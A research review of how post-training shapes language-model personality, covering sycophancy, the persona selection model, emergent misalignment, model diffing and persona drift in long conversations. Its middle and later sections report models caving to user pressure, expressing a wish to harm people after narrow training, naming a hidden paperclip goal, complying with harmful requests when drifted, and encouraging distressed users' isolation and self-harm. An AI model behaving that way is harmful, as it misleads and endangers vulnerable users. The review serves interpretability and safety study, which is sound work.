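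Post-training alone doesn't determine how readily a model yields to a user. When post-trained models were asked for an opinion and then challenged five times, Gemma 2 9B changed its position in every scenario, while Qwen 3 8B, Phi-4 Mini and LG's Exaone 3.5 never did.

### Calm answers and distress under pressure

A model can rate itself as calm on a questionnaire and still express distress when a user keeps rejecting its work. Questionnaires usually collect short ratings in a neutral setting. Even Gemma 3 27B's responses were fairly calm at first, and on the WildChat requests no model showed high frustration before the third turn.

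Averages over everyday use can also hide the problem. Suppose a model's frustration score is 0.2 in ordinary conversations and 5.5 after repeated rejection, which happens in one in 100 conversations. Its overall average is about 0.25, almost the same as that of a model that always scores 0.2.

Measuring trait directions only on neutral prompts has the same limitation. Gemma 2 27B is the predecessor of the model that Soligo and colleagues tested. Lu and colleagues found that its default was close to "calm", and Hollowell found that it had lower readings for guilt after post-training. Neither result conflicts with the distress in Gemma 3, because the versions differ and because a low reading on neutral prompts doesn't show how far the activations would move after eight rejections.

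## Does post-training select a character or build one?

A base model can already write as a patient, even-tempered adviser when the preceding text calls for one. Post-training might make this adviser the default, or it might build a new character with a combination of traits and habits that nobody in the pretraining data had. The assistant's personality scores could be the same either way, so better evidence comes from how training on one behaviour affects others, and from comparing the activations of base and instruct models.

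### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues argue mainly for selection. Under their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, from real people to fictional robots, and post-training brings out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Others had discussed the idea since at least 2022, and Marks and colleagues don't claim to have invented it.

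A strict form of this view, which they consider somewhat too strong, treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. Each training example consists of a prompt x and an answer y, and it changes the weight that the model gives to each character c:

new weight of c ∝ old weight of c × P(y | x, c).

The last factor is the probability that this character would give that answer. Suppose a base model gives a careful programmer a weight of 99% and a malicious one 1%. The malicious programmer leaves a security hole in half of their programs, and the careful one in 1%. After training on one program with a hole, the malicious programmer's weight is 34%, and after two it is 96%.

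The view that post-training selects a character would explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model only to write insecure code also leads it to express a wish to harm people. The effect doesn't occur when the training prompts openly ask for insecure code. A benign programmer and a malicious one would both comply with that request, so the examples no longer favour the malicious one.

If post-training selects a character, personality traits should shift together in combinations typical of familiar characters. For example, calm people are more likely than anxious ones to answer confused users patiently, so training on patient answers should also make the assistant calmer, even if no example involves anxiety. There would be no reason to expect this if post-training built each trait separately.

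Marks and colleagues also point to assistants that talk like characters from their training data. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When Claude Opus 4's reasoning began by mentioning a secret goal, the model went on to give the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI that the model's developer is very unlikely to have rewarded. Internal evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few directions from a large learned set. Those trained on a base model usually still work on its post-trained version.

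*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested whether a model could be taught a desired persona from the first token of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, this model scored 52.1% on a test of the persona's values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.23). On a test of misaligned behaviour, it did better than the ordinary model by an average of 3.9 points over the course of pretraining. But most of its advantage on both tests appeared only after SFT designed to bring out the persona. This fits the view that post-training selects a character, since a character in the base model should have little influence on the default personality until post-training selects it. The evidence is behavioural and concerns values and safety, not the Big Five.

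### Where the theory may be incomplete

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory explains. They warn that current tools may recognise reused representations more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence look too favourable to the theory. Post-training also evidently changed more than the choice of character for the Assistant's turn, because they found the Assistant's preferences in text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin toss, where heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

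They also discuss a possible "router" that learns to switch between characters. If training rewarded user engagement, the model might learn to pick whichever character kept each user talking, even though none of the characters had that aim. The model's average position along an agreeableness direction could then be misleading, because a model that was very warm with half its users and cool with the rest would have a moderate average that described neither character.

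In the discussion that followed the essay, one critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well, because many well-meaning programmers write insecure code. If the ordinary programmer in the example left a security hole in 40% of programs instead of 1%, one training example would raise the malicious programmer's weight only from 1% to 1.2%, and a lack of emergent misalignment would have seemed to confirm the theory. The reply was that the holes in the actual training data looked deliberate. It is also harder to dismiss a related experiment, in which a model trained on archaic bird names answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in the 19th century.

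The objection still has force, because the theory makes firm predictions only if one knows the characters' weights in advance. Researchers could try to estimate these from the base model. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) starts from the question of how much of a post-trained model's behaviour one can understand by interrogating its base model. The finding in its title suggests that base models have relevant knowledge that prompted classifiers fail to use. But detecting a character's intentions is different from predicting which character will become the default.

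The theory may also become less accurate as developers do more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in post-training, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They expect large amounts of post-training to make behaviour that doesn't come from any character more possible. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that training can easily select for human concepts such as "helpful", but calls persona theory incomplete for present and future AI. Training could also combine selection and building, by starting from a familiar character and gradually changing it until it resembles nobody in the pretraining data.

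### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The claim that post-training adds little is older than the persona selection model. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it what kind of answer to give users. They had turned a base model into a strong assistant by training it on only 1,000 examples. Other researchers adapted models by training less than 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning would, or by writing a good prompt. Critics, including Lambert, replied that models keep improving on many tasks with much more post-training.

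Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to resolve this dispute by measuring how much information a model needs in order to do a task well. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T.

The program can contain training examples, new parameters or a prompt, so this definition puts all three kinds of evidence on one scale. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. In tests on mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs as small as 151 kilobytes sometimes gave strong results. Pretraining alone made the models' best performance possible, but reaching it typically took programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training,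 much shorter programs achieved the same scores.

This suggests how a base model might be able to write as a calm adviser yet rarely do so, but it doesn't settle whether post-training selects a character or builds one. A direction with 4,096 entries, stored at 16 bits each, takes 8 kilobytes, so a program far smaller than 151 kilobytes could add a new direction to a model.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the shallow part of alignment, roughly the changes in word choice, and added it to base models. This made them safe and non-toxic, but they still did worse than the aligned models on mathematics and truthfulness. Calmness may go deeper than word choice, though an agreeable tone might seem shallow. In Gemma 3, at least, preference training had little effect when it changed only the later layers.

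### What post-training might build

The best argument that post-training builds a character is that an assistant has a combination of features found in no single character in the pretraining data. It identifies as an AI from a particular company, refuses certain requests, and answers questions about its own feelings in a particular way. Its self-reported traits also fit together more closely than a base model's do. Even if each trait came from pretraining, post-training might have created the links between them.

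In experiments by Lu and colleagues, a model could lose its identity as an AI but keep the rest of its character. When they told Qwen 3 32B to act as an economist and asked where it came from, its answer was normally that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the Assistant, its answer described a birth in São Paulo and still discussed markets.

To look for internal features that post-training adds, researchers use a crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. A crosscoder runs the same text through the base model and the chat model, and explains both sets of activations with one list of learned features, or latents:

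h_base ≈ Σ f_j · d_j,base

h_chat ≈ Σ f_j · d_j,chat

Here f_j is how strongly latent j is active on the text. Both models share the same f_j, but each has its own vector d_j. If the base model's vector for a latent has length zero, only the chat model seems to use that latent.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied this method to a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder reported 3,176 chat-only latents, but most were false alarms. The cause was a penalty meant to keep the explanation simple, which charges each latent

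f_j × (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖).

Suppose both models represent the same concept with a vector of length 1, and its activation is 2. The crosscoder's penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 for a single shared latent, and 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 for a base-only latent plus a chat-only latent. Because the penalty doesn't favor the shared version, a concept that both models have may show up as chat-only. The penalty can also shrink a base vector to zero if the concept matters less in the base model than in the chat model.

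To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each latent's chat vector explained the base model's activations. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents and doesn't penalise vector length. A shared latent counts once towards that number while a separate pair counts twice, so training favours shared latents, and most of the false alarms disappeared.

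### What was specific to the chat model?

The remaining chat-only latents were much easier to interpret. Several responded to different reasons for refusing, such as requests for harmful instructions or remarks based on stereotypes. Another responded when the user said something false, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

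The latent closest to a Big Five trait responded to questions about personal experiences and emotions. Its activation was 57.1 when the user asked Gemma "When were you scared?" and 15.7 for "When are people scared?" Post-training thus seems to have set questions about the model's own fear apart from questions about people's fear. But the latent's response to these questions doesn't show whether Gemma answers them calmly.

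These latents had a considerable effect on the output. Minder and colleagues added chat-specific vectors to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the next-token probabilities with the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens they measured, the more chat-specific half of the latents closed 50% of the gap, while the less specific half closed 6%. Adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap over those tokens, but only 59% over whole answers. Adding what the crosscoder had failed to explain closed slightly more than 59% over whole answers, so the crosscoder could easily have missed features that affect tone throughout a long reply.

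Marks and colleagues note that under 1% of the latents in this study were specific to the chat model. This seems to favour selection, but the figure may be far too low. Crosscoders are biased towards shared latents because a single shared latent helps explain both models. In the follow-up *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference h_chat − h_base. This yielded many more chat-specific latents and closed 88% of the gap in output, compared with 60% for the crosscoder.

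Even a genuinely chat-specific latent may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a feature learned in post-training from an existing one that has become active in different situations. For example, a latent for the user's false statements might be new, or it might be the base model's representation of falsehood, which the chat model now uses to decide when to correct someone.

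Dumas and colleagues also replaced the layers of base Gemma with those of the chat version, a few at a time. With half the layers replaced, the model began to follow instructions. But when asked who had trained them, the partly converted models said they were ChatGPT, from OpenAI. The model correctly named Gemma and Google only after the researchers had replaced layers 20 to 25. Their explanation is that the chat layers represented "being a chatbot", and the remaining base layers turned this into the chatbot best known from the pretraining data. On this reading, even the AI identity began as a character familiar from pretraining, and post-training then supplied details such as its name and developer.

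Later versions of the crosscoder can look for differences between models more directly. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) studies narrowly fine-tuned models. In a model with emergent misalignment, one of the strongest latents for steering was most active on words such as "roleplay", "pretend" and "character". This fits the idea that narrow training can select a character, although the words that activate a latent most are only a rough guide to what it does.

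In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some latents for each model in advance. This method found more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model in a simulation, but also produced more false alarms. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, so their results don't show what post-training added. Llama's persona vectors for sycophancy, evil and hallucination had cosine similarities of at most 0.38, 0.35 and 0.26 with any of the crosscoder's 131,072 latents. These values are well above the maximum of about 0.08 expected by chance in 4,096 dimensions, but no single latent matched a trait. Post-training could build a new trait direction by combining old latents in a new way, and a search for single new latents could miss that change in personality.

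### Small adapters for the Big Five

*Persona Cartography* (2026) deals directly with the Big Five, but it changes a model's weights and measures the resulting behaviour, without locating trait directions in the activations. The researchers trained ten adapters, one to raise and one to lower each trait. An adapter leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

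W → W + s·BA.

The number s sets the strength of the effect, and a negative s reverses it. The researchers started from a short description of each trait and used a version of *Open Character Training* in which a teacher model wrote the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each of the ten adapters changed its own trait more than the other traits, both on the TRAIT questionnaire and in text graded by a judge model. The adapters were not fully independent, but combining two produced roughly the sum of their effects. In Gemma 3 27B, the neuroticism adapters raised or lowered the model's expressed frustration when users kept rejecting its answers. A control adapter, trained not to change any trait, changed how often Llama wrongly apologised almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. Some of the measured effects therefore come from the training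 procedure rather than the trait.

The adapters still worked when B and A were reduced to a single column b and a single row a. Such an adapter changes the matrix's output for an input h by

s·b·(a · h).

The adapter always adds the same vector b, scaled by a · h. This is close to steering, except that the scale depends on the input. A change in a Big Five trait therefore needs only one added direction per matrix. Comparing these vectors with the base model's trait directions would show whether the adapters reuse those directions, but the researchers did not report this.

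They did test whether the adapters depend on the instruct model's weights. They mixed the weights of the base and instruct versions,

W_t = W_base + t × (W_instruct − W_base),

and applied the adapters to the mixtures. The adapters still worked at t = 0.25, with three quarters of the post-training change removed. This suggests that they rely largely on machinery that the base model already has. Below that point their effect weakened, but the reason is unclear, because a model closer to the base version may also fail to answer multiple-choice questions properly. A quarter of the weight change might also be enough to produce most of an assistant's behaviour.

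Another test used a model trained only on text from before 1930, so it had no exposure to AI. The researchers had to rewrite the trait descriptions for "a correspondent of the year 1928". The results were mixed, but some adapters clearly worked, including one for low conscientiousness. A model can evidently acquire such a trait without any concept of an AI assistant.

The Big Five may not best describe how an assistant varies. A search without preset traits used 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each between Llama and simulated users. After each conversation, Llama answered 72 two-option questions. Factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to vary together, found four factors: tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to teach) and epistemic caution. These factors partly reappeared when Qwen 2.5 7B answered the same questions about the conversations.

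The Big Five describe differences between people, whereas these factors describe how one assistant varies between conversations. A single person's behaviour over 2,500 conversations might not produce the Big Five either, so the mismatch does not show that post-training has built something unlike a human character. The factors also depend on which questions the researchers asked. A fairer comparison would apply the same analysis to a base model while it voices ordinary human characters.

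### Four kinds of change

"Selection" and "building" each cover more than one kind of internal change. Consider a direction for agreeableness in the base model. Post-training might leave it alone and give the assistant a new default position along it. It might change the direction's links to behaviour, so that different prompts activate it or the same activation affects the text differently. It might rotate the direction, so that the instruct model distinguishes agreeable from disagreeable text in a partly different way. Or it might create a new direction that had nothing to do with agreeableness in the base model. Several of these changes could happen together, but different observations can separate them:

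| Possibilities | What would separate them |
|---|---|
| New default or changed links | Compare many kinds of prompt, and add equal pushes to both models. With only a new default, the shift is similar for all prompts and the pushes have equal effects. |
| New default or rotated direction | Build both models' directions from the same texts. Without rotation, they are as similar as two directions from random halves of one model's data. |
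| New default or new direction | Remove the base direction from the instruct direction and steer the instruct model with the remainder. With only a new default, the trait does not change. |
| Changed links or rotated direction | Use the base direction to classify text in the instruct model. If it works as well as the instruct model's own direction, only the links have changed. |
| Changed links or new direction | Steer the base model with the instruct direction. If the trait increases, the base model could already use that direction. |
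| Rotated direction or new direction | Measure the overlap between the directions. Partial overlap suggests rotation. Almost none, with no effect in the base model, suggests a new direction. |

The similarity tests need some care, because vectors can differ in ways that don't affect the output.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran several of these tests on truthfulness and refusal. The direction that separates true from false statements was very similar in base and post-trained models, and the direction from either model could steer the other model. These results show little sign that post-training rotated the truthfulness direction or created a new one.

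For refusal, however, Du and colleagues found that the base and post-trained directions differed. They built each direction from the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. The post-trained direction worked in base models, so base models can already respond to a push towards refusal, but the base direction had limited effect in post-trained models. One explanation is that the base direction mainly represents whether a request is harmful, and that post-training links this to refusing. Post-training would then have changed the links and rotated the existing direction, without needing to create a wholly new one.

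*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that classifiers detected emotional content equally well in base and instruct models, although post-training had rearranged the representations. This counts against post-training creating emotional representations from scratch, and is compatible with rotation. In OLMo, the trait directions from pretraining still worked after post-training, but with different strengths, which suggests that the links changed but doesn't rule out rotation.

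For agreeableness, post-training most likely set a new default along an existing direction. Base models contain usable information about the trait, and steering them towards the Assistant makes their self-descriptions friendlier. The adapters' success at t = 0.25 also fits this account. But no study has measured the shift itself along a Big Five direction, and post-training may also have changed some links between traits and behaviour. In *Persona Cartography*, lowering Llama's agreeableness made it comply with more harmful requests, and raising it made Llama refuse more harmless ones, although a disagreeable person might be expected to refuse more often. This may be because the description of agreeableness used in training included altruism as well as compliance. Testing the same adapters on a base model that can answer such requests would help show whether post-training created the link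 between agreeableness and refusal.

A simple change of default explains emotional stability less well. Gemma 3's position along the trait direction on neutral prompts can't explain its distress under repeated rejection. A change in the links between criticism and distress could explain it. The Gemma 2 latent for questions about the model's own fear shows that post-training can change when emotion-related features become active.

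## Does the assistant stay where post-training put it?

Post-training sets a model's weights, but the model's position along a trait direction also depends on the text it is processing. A transformer's attention layers bring information from earlier tokens into the activation at the current token. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate that after 100 tokens, each new prediction by Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions. A distressed message can therefore affect the model's activations many turns later.

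Nobody seems to have tracked a model's position along a Big Five direction through a long conversation. The closest internal measurements are of the Assistant Axis and traits such as empathy, and the other evidence is behavioural. All of this evidence comes from post-trained models.

### Which conversations move the assistant

Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users who talked to the three instruct models whose characters the researchers had mapped. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical talk about AI. For each domain, the researchers invented five users with 20 topics each, for 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They averaged the activations over each of the instruct models' replies and projected the average onto the Assistant Axis, the direction from role-played characters to the default assistant.

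The models stayed close to their default during coding and writing. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations they moved well away from it, a shift Lu and colleagues call persona drift. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users, although no user was trying to bypass the models' safety training.

Lu and colleagues tested what predicts a model's position by turning each user message into an embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning. A regression on these embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection of the next reply, but only 10% of the variance in how far the projection had changed since the previous reply. They conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before.

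The low figure for the change is compatible with this conclusion. Suppose that position depends only on the latest message, which explains a share V of its variance, and on random noise. The change between two replies then depends on two messages, and the latest one alone explains a share

V(1 − ρ)² / [2V(1 − ρ) + 2(1 − V)],

where ρ is the correlation between the effects of successive messages. With V = 0.65 and unrelated messages (ρ = 0), the share is about 33%. With ρ = 0.55, which is plausible because people tend to stay on a subject, it falls to 10%.

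However, the regression doesn't rule out an influence from earlier turns. A message from the middle of a therapy-like conversation usually reveals what kind of conversation it belongs to, so its embedding may predict the projection partly because it reflects what came before. Putting the same message after different histories would separate the message's influence from that of the earlier turns. Beckmann and Butlin report a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B in which the region associated with the assistant was active while the model wrote its own tokens but not while it processed the user's. This fits the idea that the model largely recomputes its position for each reply.

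Models stayed near the default when users asked for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits or practical instructions. They moved away from it when users disclosed strong emotions, pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, asked it to describe experiences, or wanted creative writing in a particular voice. This movement can be reversed. In one conversation, Qwen began far from its default because the user had given it a criminal role. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, its projection returned to the assistant's range. Qwen had consistently complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the repeated runs.

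### Is it harmful to be far from the default?

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position on the axis predicts its later behavior. They created 2,750 opening exchanges by combining 275 roles with ten harmless questions, and measured the projection of each first reply onto the axis. They then followed each opening with 440 different harmful requests, one at a time. The farther the first reply was from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the model gave a harmful answer to the second message, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value. Models that started near the assistant's end very rarely gave harmful answers.

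Given these correlations, position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers. Much of the rest presumably depended on which character the model was playing. For example, the angel and the demon were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how unlike the assistant a character is, whereas a direction for agreeableness would probably separate the two. The roles also came from explicit instructions, so the correlations may not apply to a model that has drifted during a conversation about grief.

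Some case studies do show harm after such drift. When a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B, the model's projection slowly fell. Llama began calling the relationship special and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Qwen promised another isolated user that it would always be there, and encouraged their withdrawal from other people. Both models were affectionate and accommodating, so a judge might have rated them highly agreeable. A model can evidently leave its default character by becoming too warm as well as by becoming hostile.

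### Holding the projection in place

To test whether keeping a model near its default prevents harm, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which changes an activation only if its projection falls below a threshold τ:

h → h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one. Suppose that τ is 3. An activation with a projection of 2 gives min(2 − 3, 0) = −1, so the formula adds v once and raises the projection to 3. With a projection of 4, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays as it was. Ordinary steering would have pushed both activations by the same amount.

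Capping helped only when the researchers applied it to several layers at once. The best settings used eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts designed to make the models behave harmfully, these settings cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, while scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed. When the researchers replayed the case studies with the same user messages, the capped models suggested contact with other people instead of encouraging isolation.

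This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the models' behavior changed when the researchers changed the projection. But capping gives only partial protection. Without it, the models tested on such prompts gave harmful replies to between 65% and 89% of them, so a 60% cut would still leave harmful replies to roughly a quarter to a third. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings partly by their results on these tests, so the figures may somewhat overstate the benefit.

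Capping probably affects ordinary replies as well as unusual states. The researchers set the threshold at about the level of the average default answer. If default answers are spread evenly around that average, about half of them would be below the threshold, and capping would push them further towards the assistant's end. Even so, capping lowered scores on the ability tests only slightly.

### How loose is the tether?

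Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers models towards a region of possible characters but "only loosely tethers" them to it, and they repeat this in the 2026 version for ICML, a machine-learning conference. The conversations clearly show that the default isn't fixed, but it's harder to say how weakly post-training holds it in place without a comparison. Lu and colleagues did not test whether a base model prompted to act as an assistant would drift much further in the same conversations. If it would, post-training has made the character considerably more stable.

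Some of the movement is also appropriate. Someone who has just lost a parent and someone debugging a program need different kinds of reply, and a model whose activations were the same for both might well sound cold. Researchers could measure how much movement the topic requires by running good replies from human counsellors through the model and projecting the activations onto the axis. Only movement beyond that level would suggest a change of character.

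The axis may also partly reflect writing style, as in the base-model experiments. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used a similar direction only for measurement and found that a model may distinguish its assistant from role-played characters partly by the same features that distinguish assistant answers from stories. A reply about what it is like to be an AI could therefore have a low projection on the axis because it reads like a first-person narrative.

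Lu and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users are another weakness. People might change the subject sooner than a model told to play a troubled user. Language models also influence one another's style. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When two copies of the same model debated, their replies settled into a region of text embeddings characteristic of that model. When different models debated, each model's replies moved towards the other's region. Claude Haiku had a strong influence on other models, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The assistants in the Lu study might have picked up some of the style of the models playing the users, although using three different models makes this less likely to explain the whole result.

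The debates between models that Ko and Geiping studied also became friendlier. From early to late turns, agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on their measure and negativity fell from 0.31 to 0.13. This is behavioural evidence against a general decline in agreeableness over long conversations, although such debates are an unusual setting.

In other experiments, models drifted back towards their default. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, told DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to be either sarcastic or cold. They then replayed 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, covering entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. Over the conversations, both styles moved back towards the models' usual warmth. The default itself may have caused this, or the system prompt may have lost influence as the conversations grew longer. Because the scripts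 were fixed in advance, the users could not respond to a change in a model's manner or encourage it, so drift away from the default had less chance to build up.

The first answer in a conversation may also be unrepresentative. *Model vs. User* (2026) tracked the balance between self-direction and security in replies by Qwen3-14B. Even without steering, the model expressed its values strongly in the first turn, then moved to a milder position in line with the user's. Most measurements of default personality described earlier come from single answers, so they may overstate how strongly a model shows the same traits later in a conversation. However, this result is about values and comes only from the model's replies, not its internal activations.

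### Drift in real coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used records of 57 real coding-assistant sessions, some thousands of turns long. At various points they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. A judge model scored the answer from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like it was. The researchers subtracted this score from the one the tested model got after meaningless filler text of equal length, so a positive gap indicates drift toward less assistant-like answers.

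With one long session as the context, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Across all 57 sessions, the shift in Claude Sonnet 5 was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Extracts from unrelated sessions produced a similar shift, so it seems to come from the kind of material in the context rather than gradual build-up over one particular history. Later tests on newer models gave gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so drift by this measure varies widely among current models.

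The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judge models, so even its direction varied. The judges' results were more consistent on which models drift most.

These results are compatible with the finding that coding keeps models near their default, because Ding and colleagues measured something different. They scored "I don't have preferences" as assistant-like and a plain "Python" as drift, but a model that names a favourite language is no less kind or calm. A short reminder that they had no aesthetic preferences brought most models close to the maximum score, but it came close to supplying the answer that the judge scored highly.

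Ding and colleagues also steered Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis after a coding session. The projection recovered, but the judge's score fell by 0.24. A model's position on the axis can therefore recover without its manner becoming more assistant-like. The test is limited because the researchers didn't check whether steering had made the text less fluent, and they steered at only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues needed several.

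### Following single traits from turn to turn

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, come closer to measuring agreeableness. They built directions for empathy, toxicity, sycophancy and three other traits in the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B. After each user message, they projected the activation at its last token and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. In simulated conversations, they sent messages designed to bring out either end of each trait, under a system prompt for an ordinary assistant and under one that encouraged role-play. The table shows the average change in score for the three traits most relevant to agreeableness:

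| Trait and aim of the message | Assistant prompt | Role-play prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Raise empathy | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| Lower empathy | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Raise toxicity | +0.24 | +0.26 |
| Lower toxicity | −0.28 | −0.27 |
| Raise sycophancy | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Lower sycophancy | −0.23 | −0.14 |

Across all six traits, the average size of the change was 0.23 with the assistant prompt and 0.25 with the role-play prompt. The difference is statistically significant but small, so telling the model to be an assistant did little to stabilize its trait scores.

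A single message that invited empathy raised the empathy score by about a third of the scale. In the Lu study, emotional disclosures moved models away from the assistant's end of the Assistant Axis. The two studies used different models and directions, but together they suggest a model can drift from its default while becoming more empathetic.

The researchers also had 246 people talk to the model for ten minutes at a time. In one conversation, the empathy score started at 0.08, dropped to −0.65 when the person asked about retirement savings, and averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns. In the simulations, messages designed to lower empathy produced a far smaller drop. The score may depend partly on whether the subject is emotional or practical, which would make it a poor measure of a lasting trait.

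That participant did find the model robotic and uncaring, but another, who asked for advice on making friends, gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, although its empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. Karny and colleagues treat the activations as the standard, so they count this as the participant's mistake. They had checked the scores against system prompts that asked for different levels of each trait, and the two agreed closely (R² of at least 0.90). But this doesn't show that the scores track the tone of replies in a free conversation. The scores are measured at the end of the user's message, so they may capture the topic better than the answer, and the participant's rating may have been the more accurate one.
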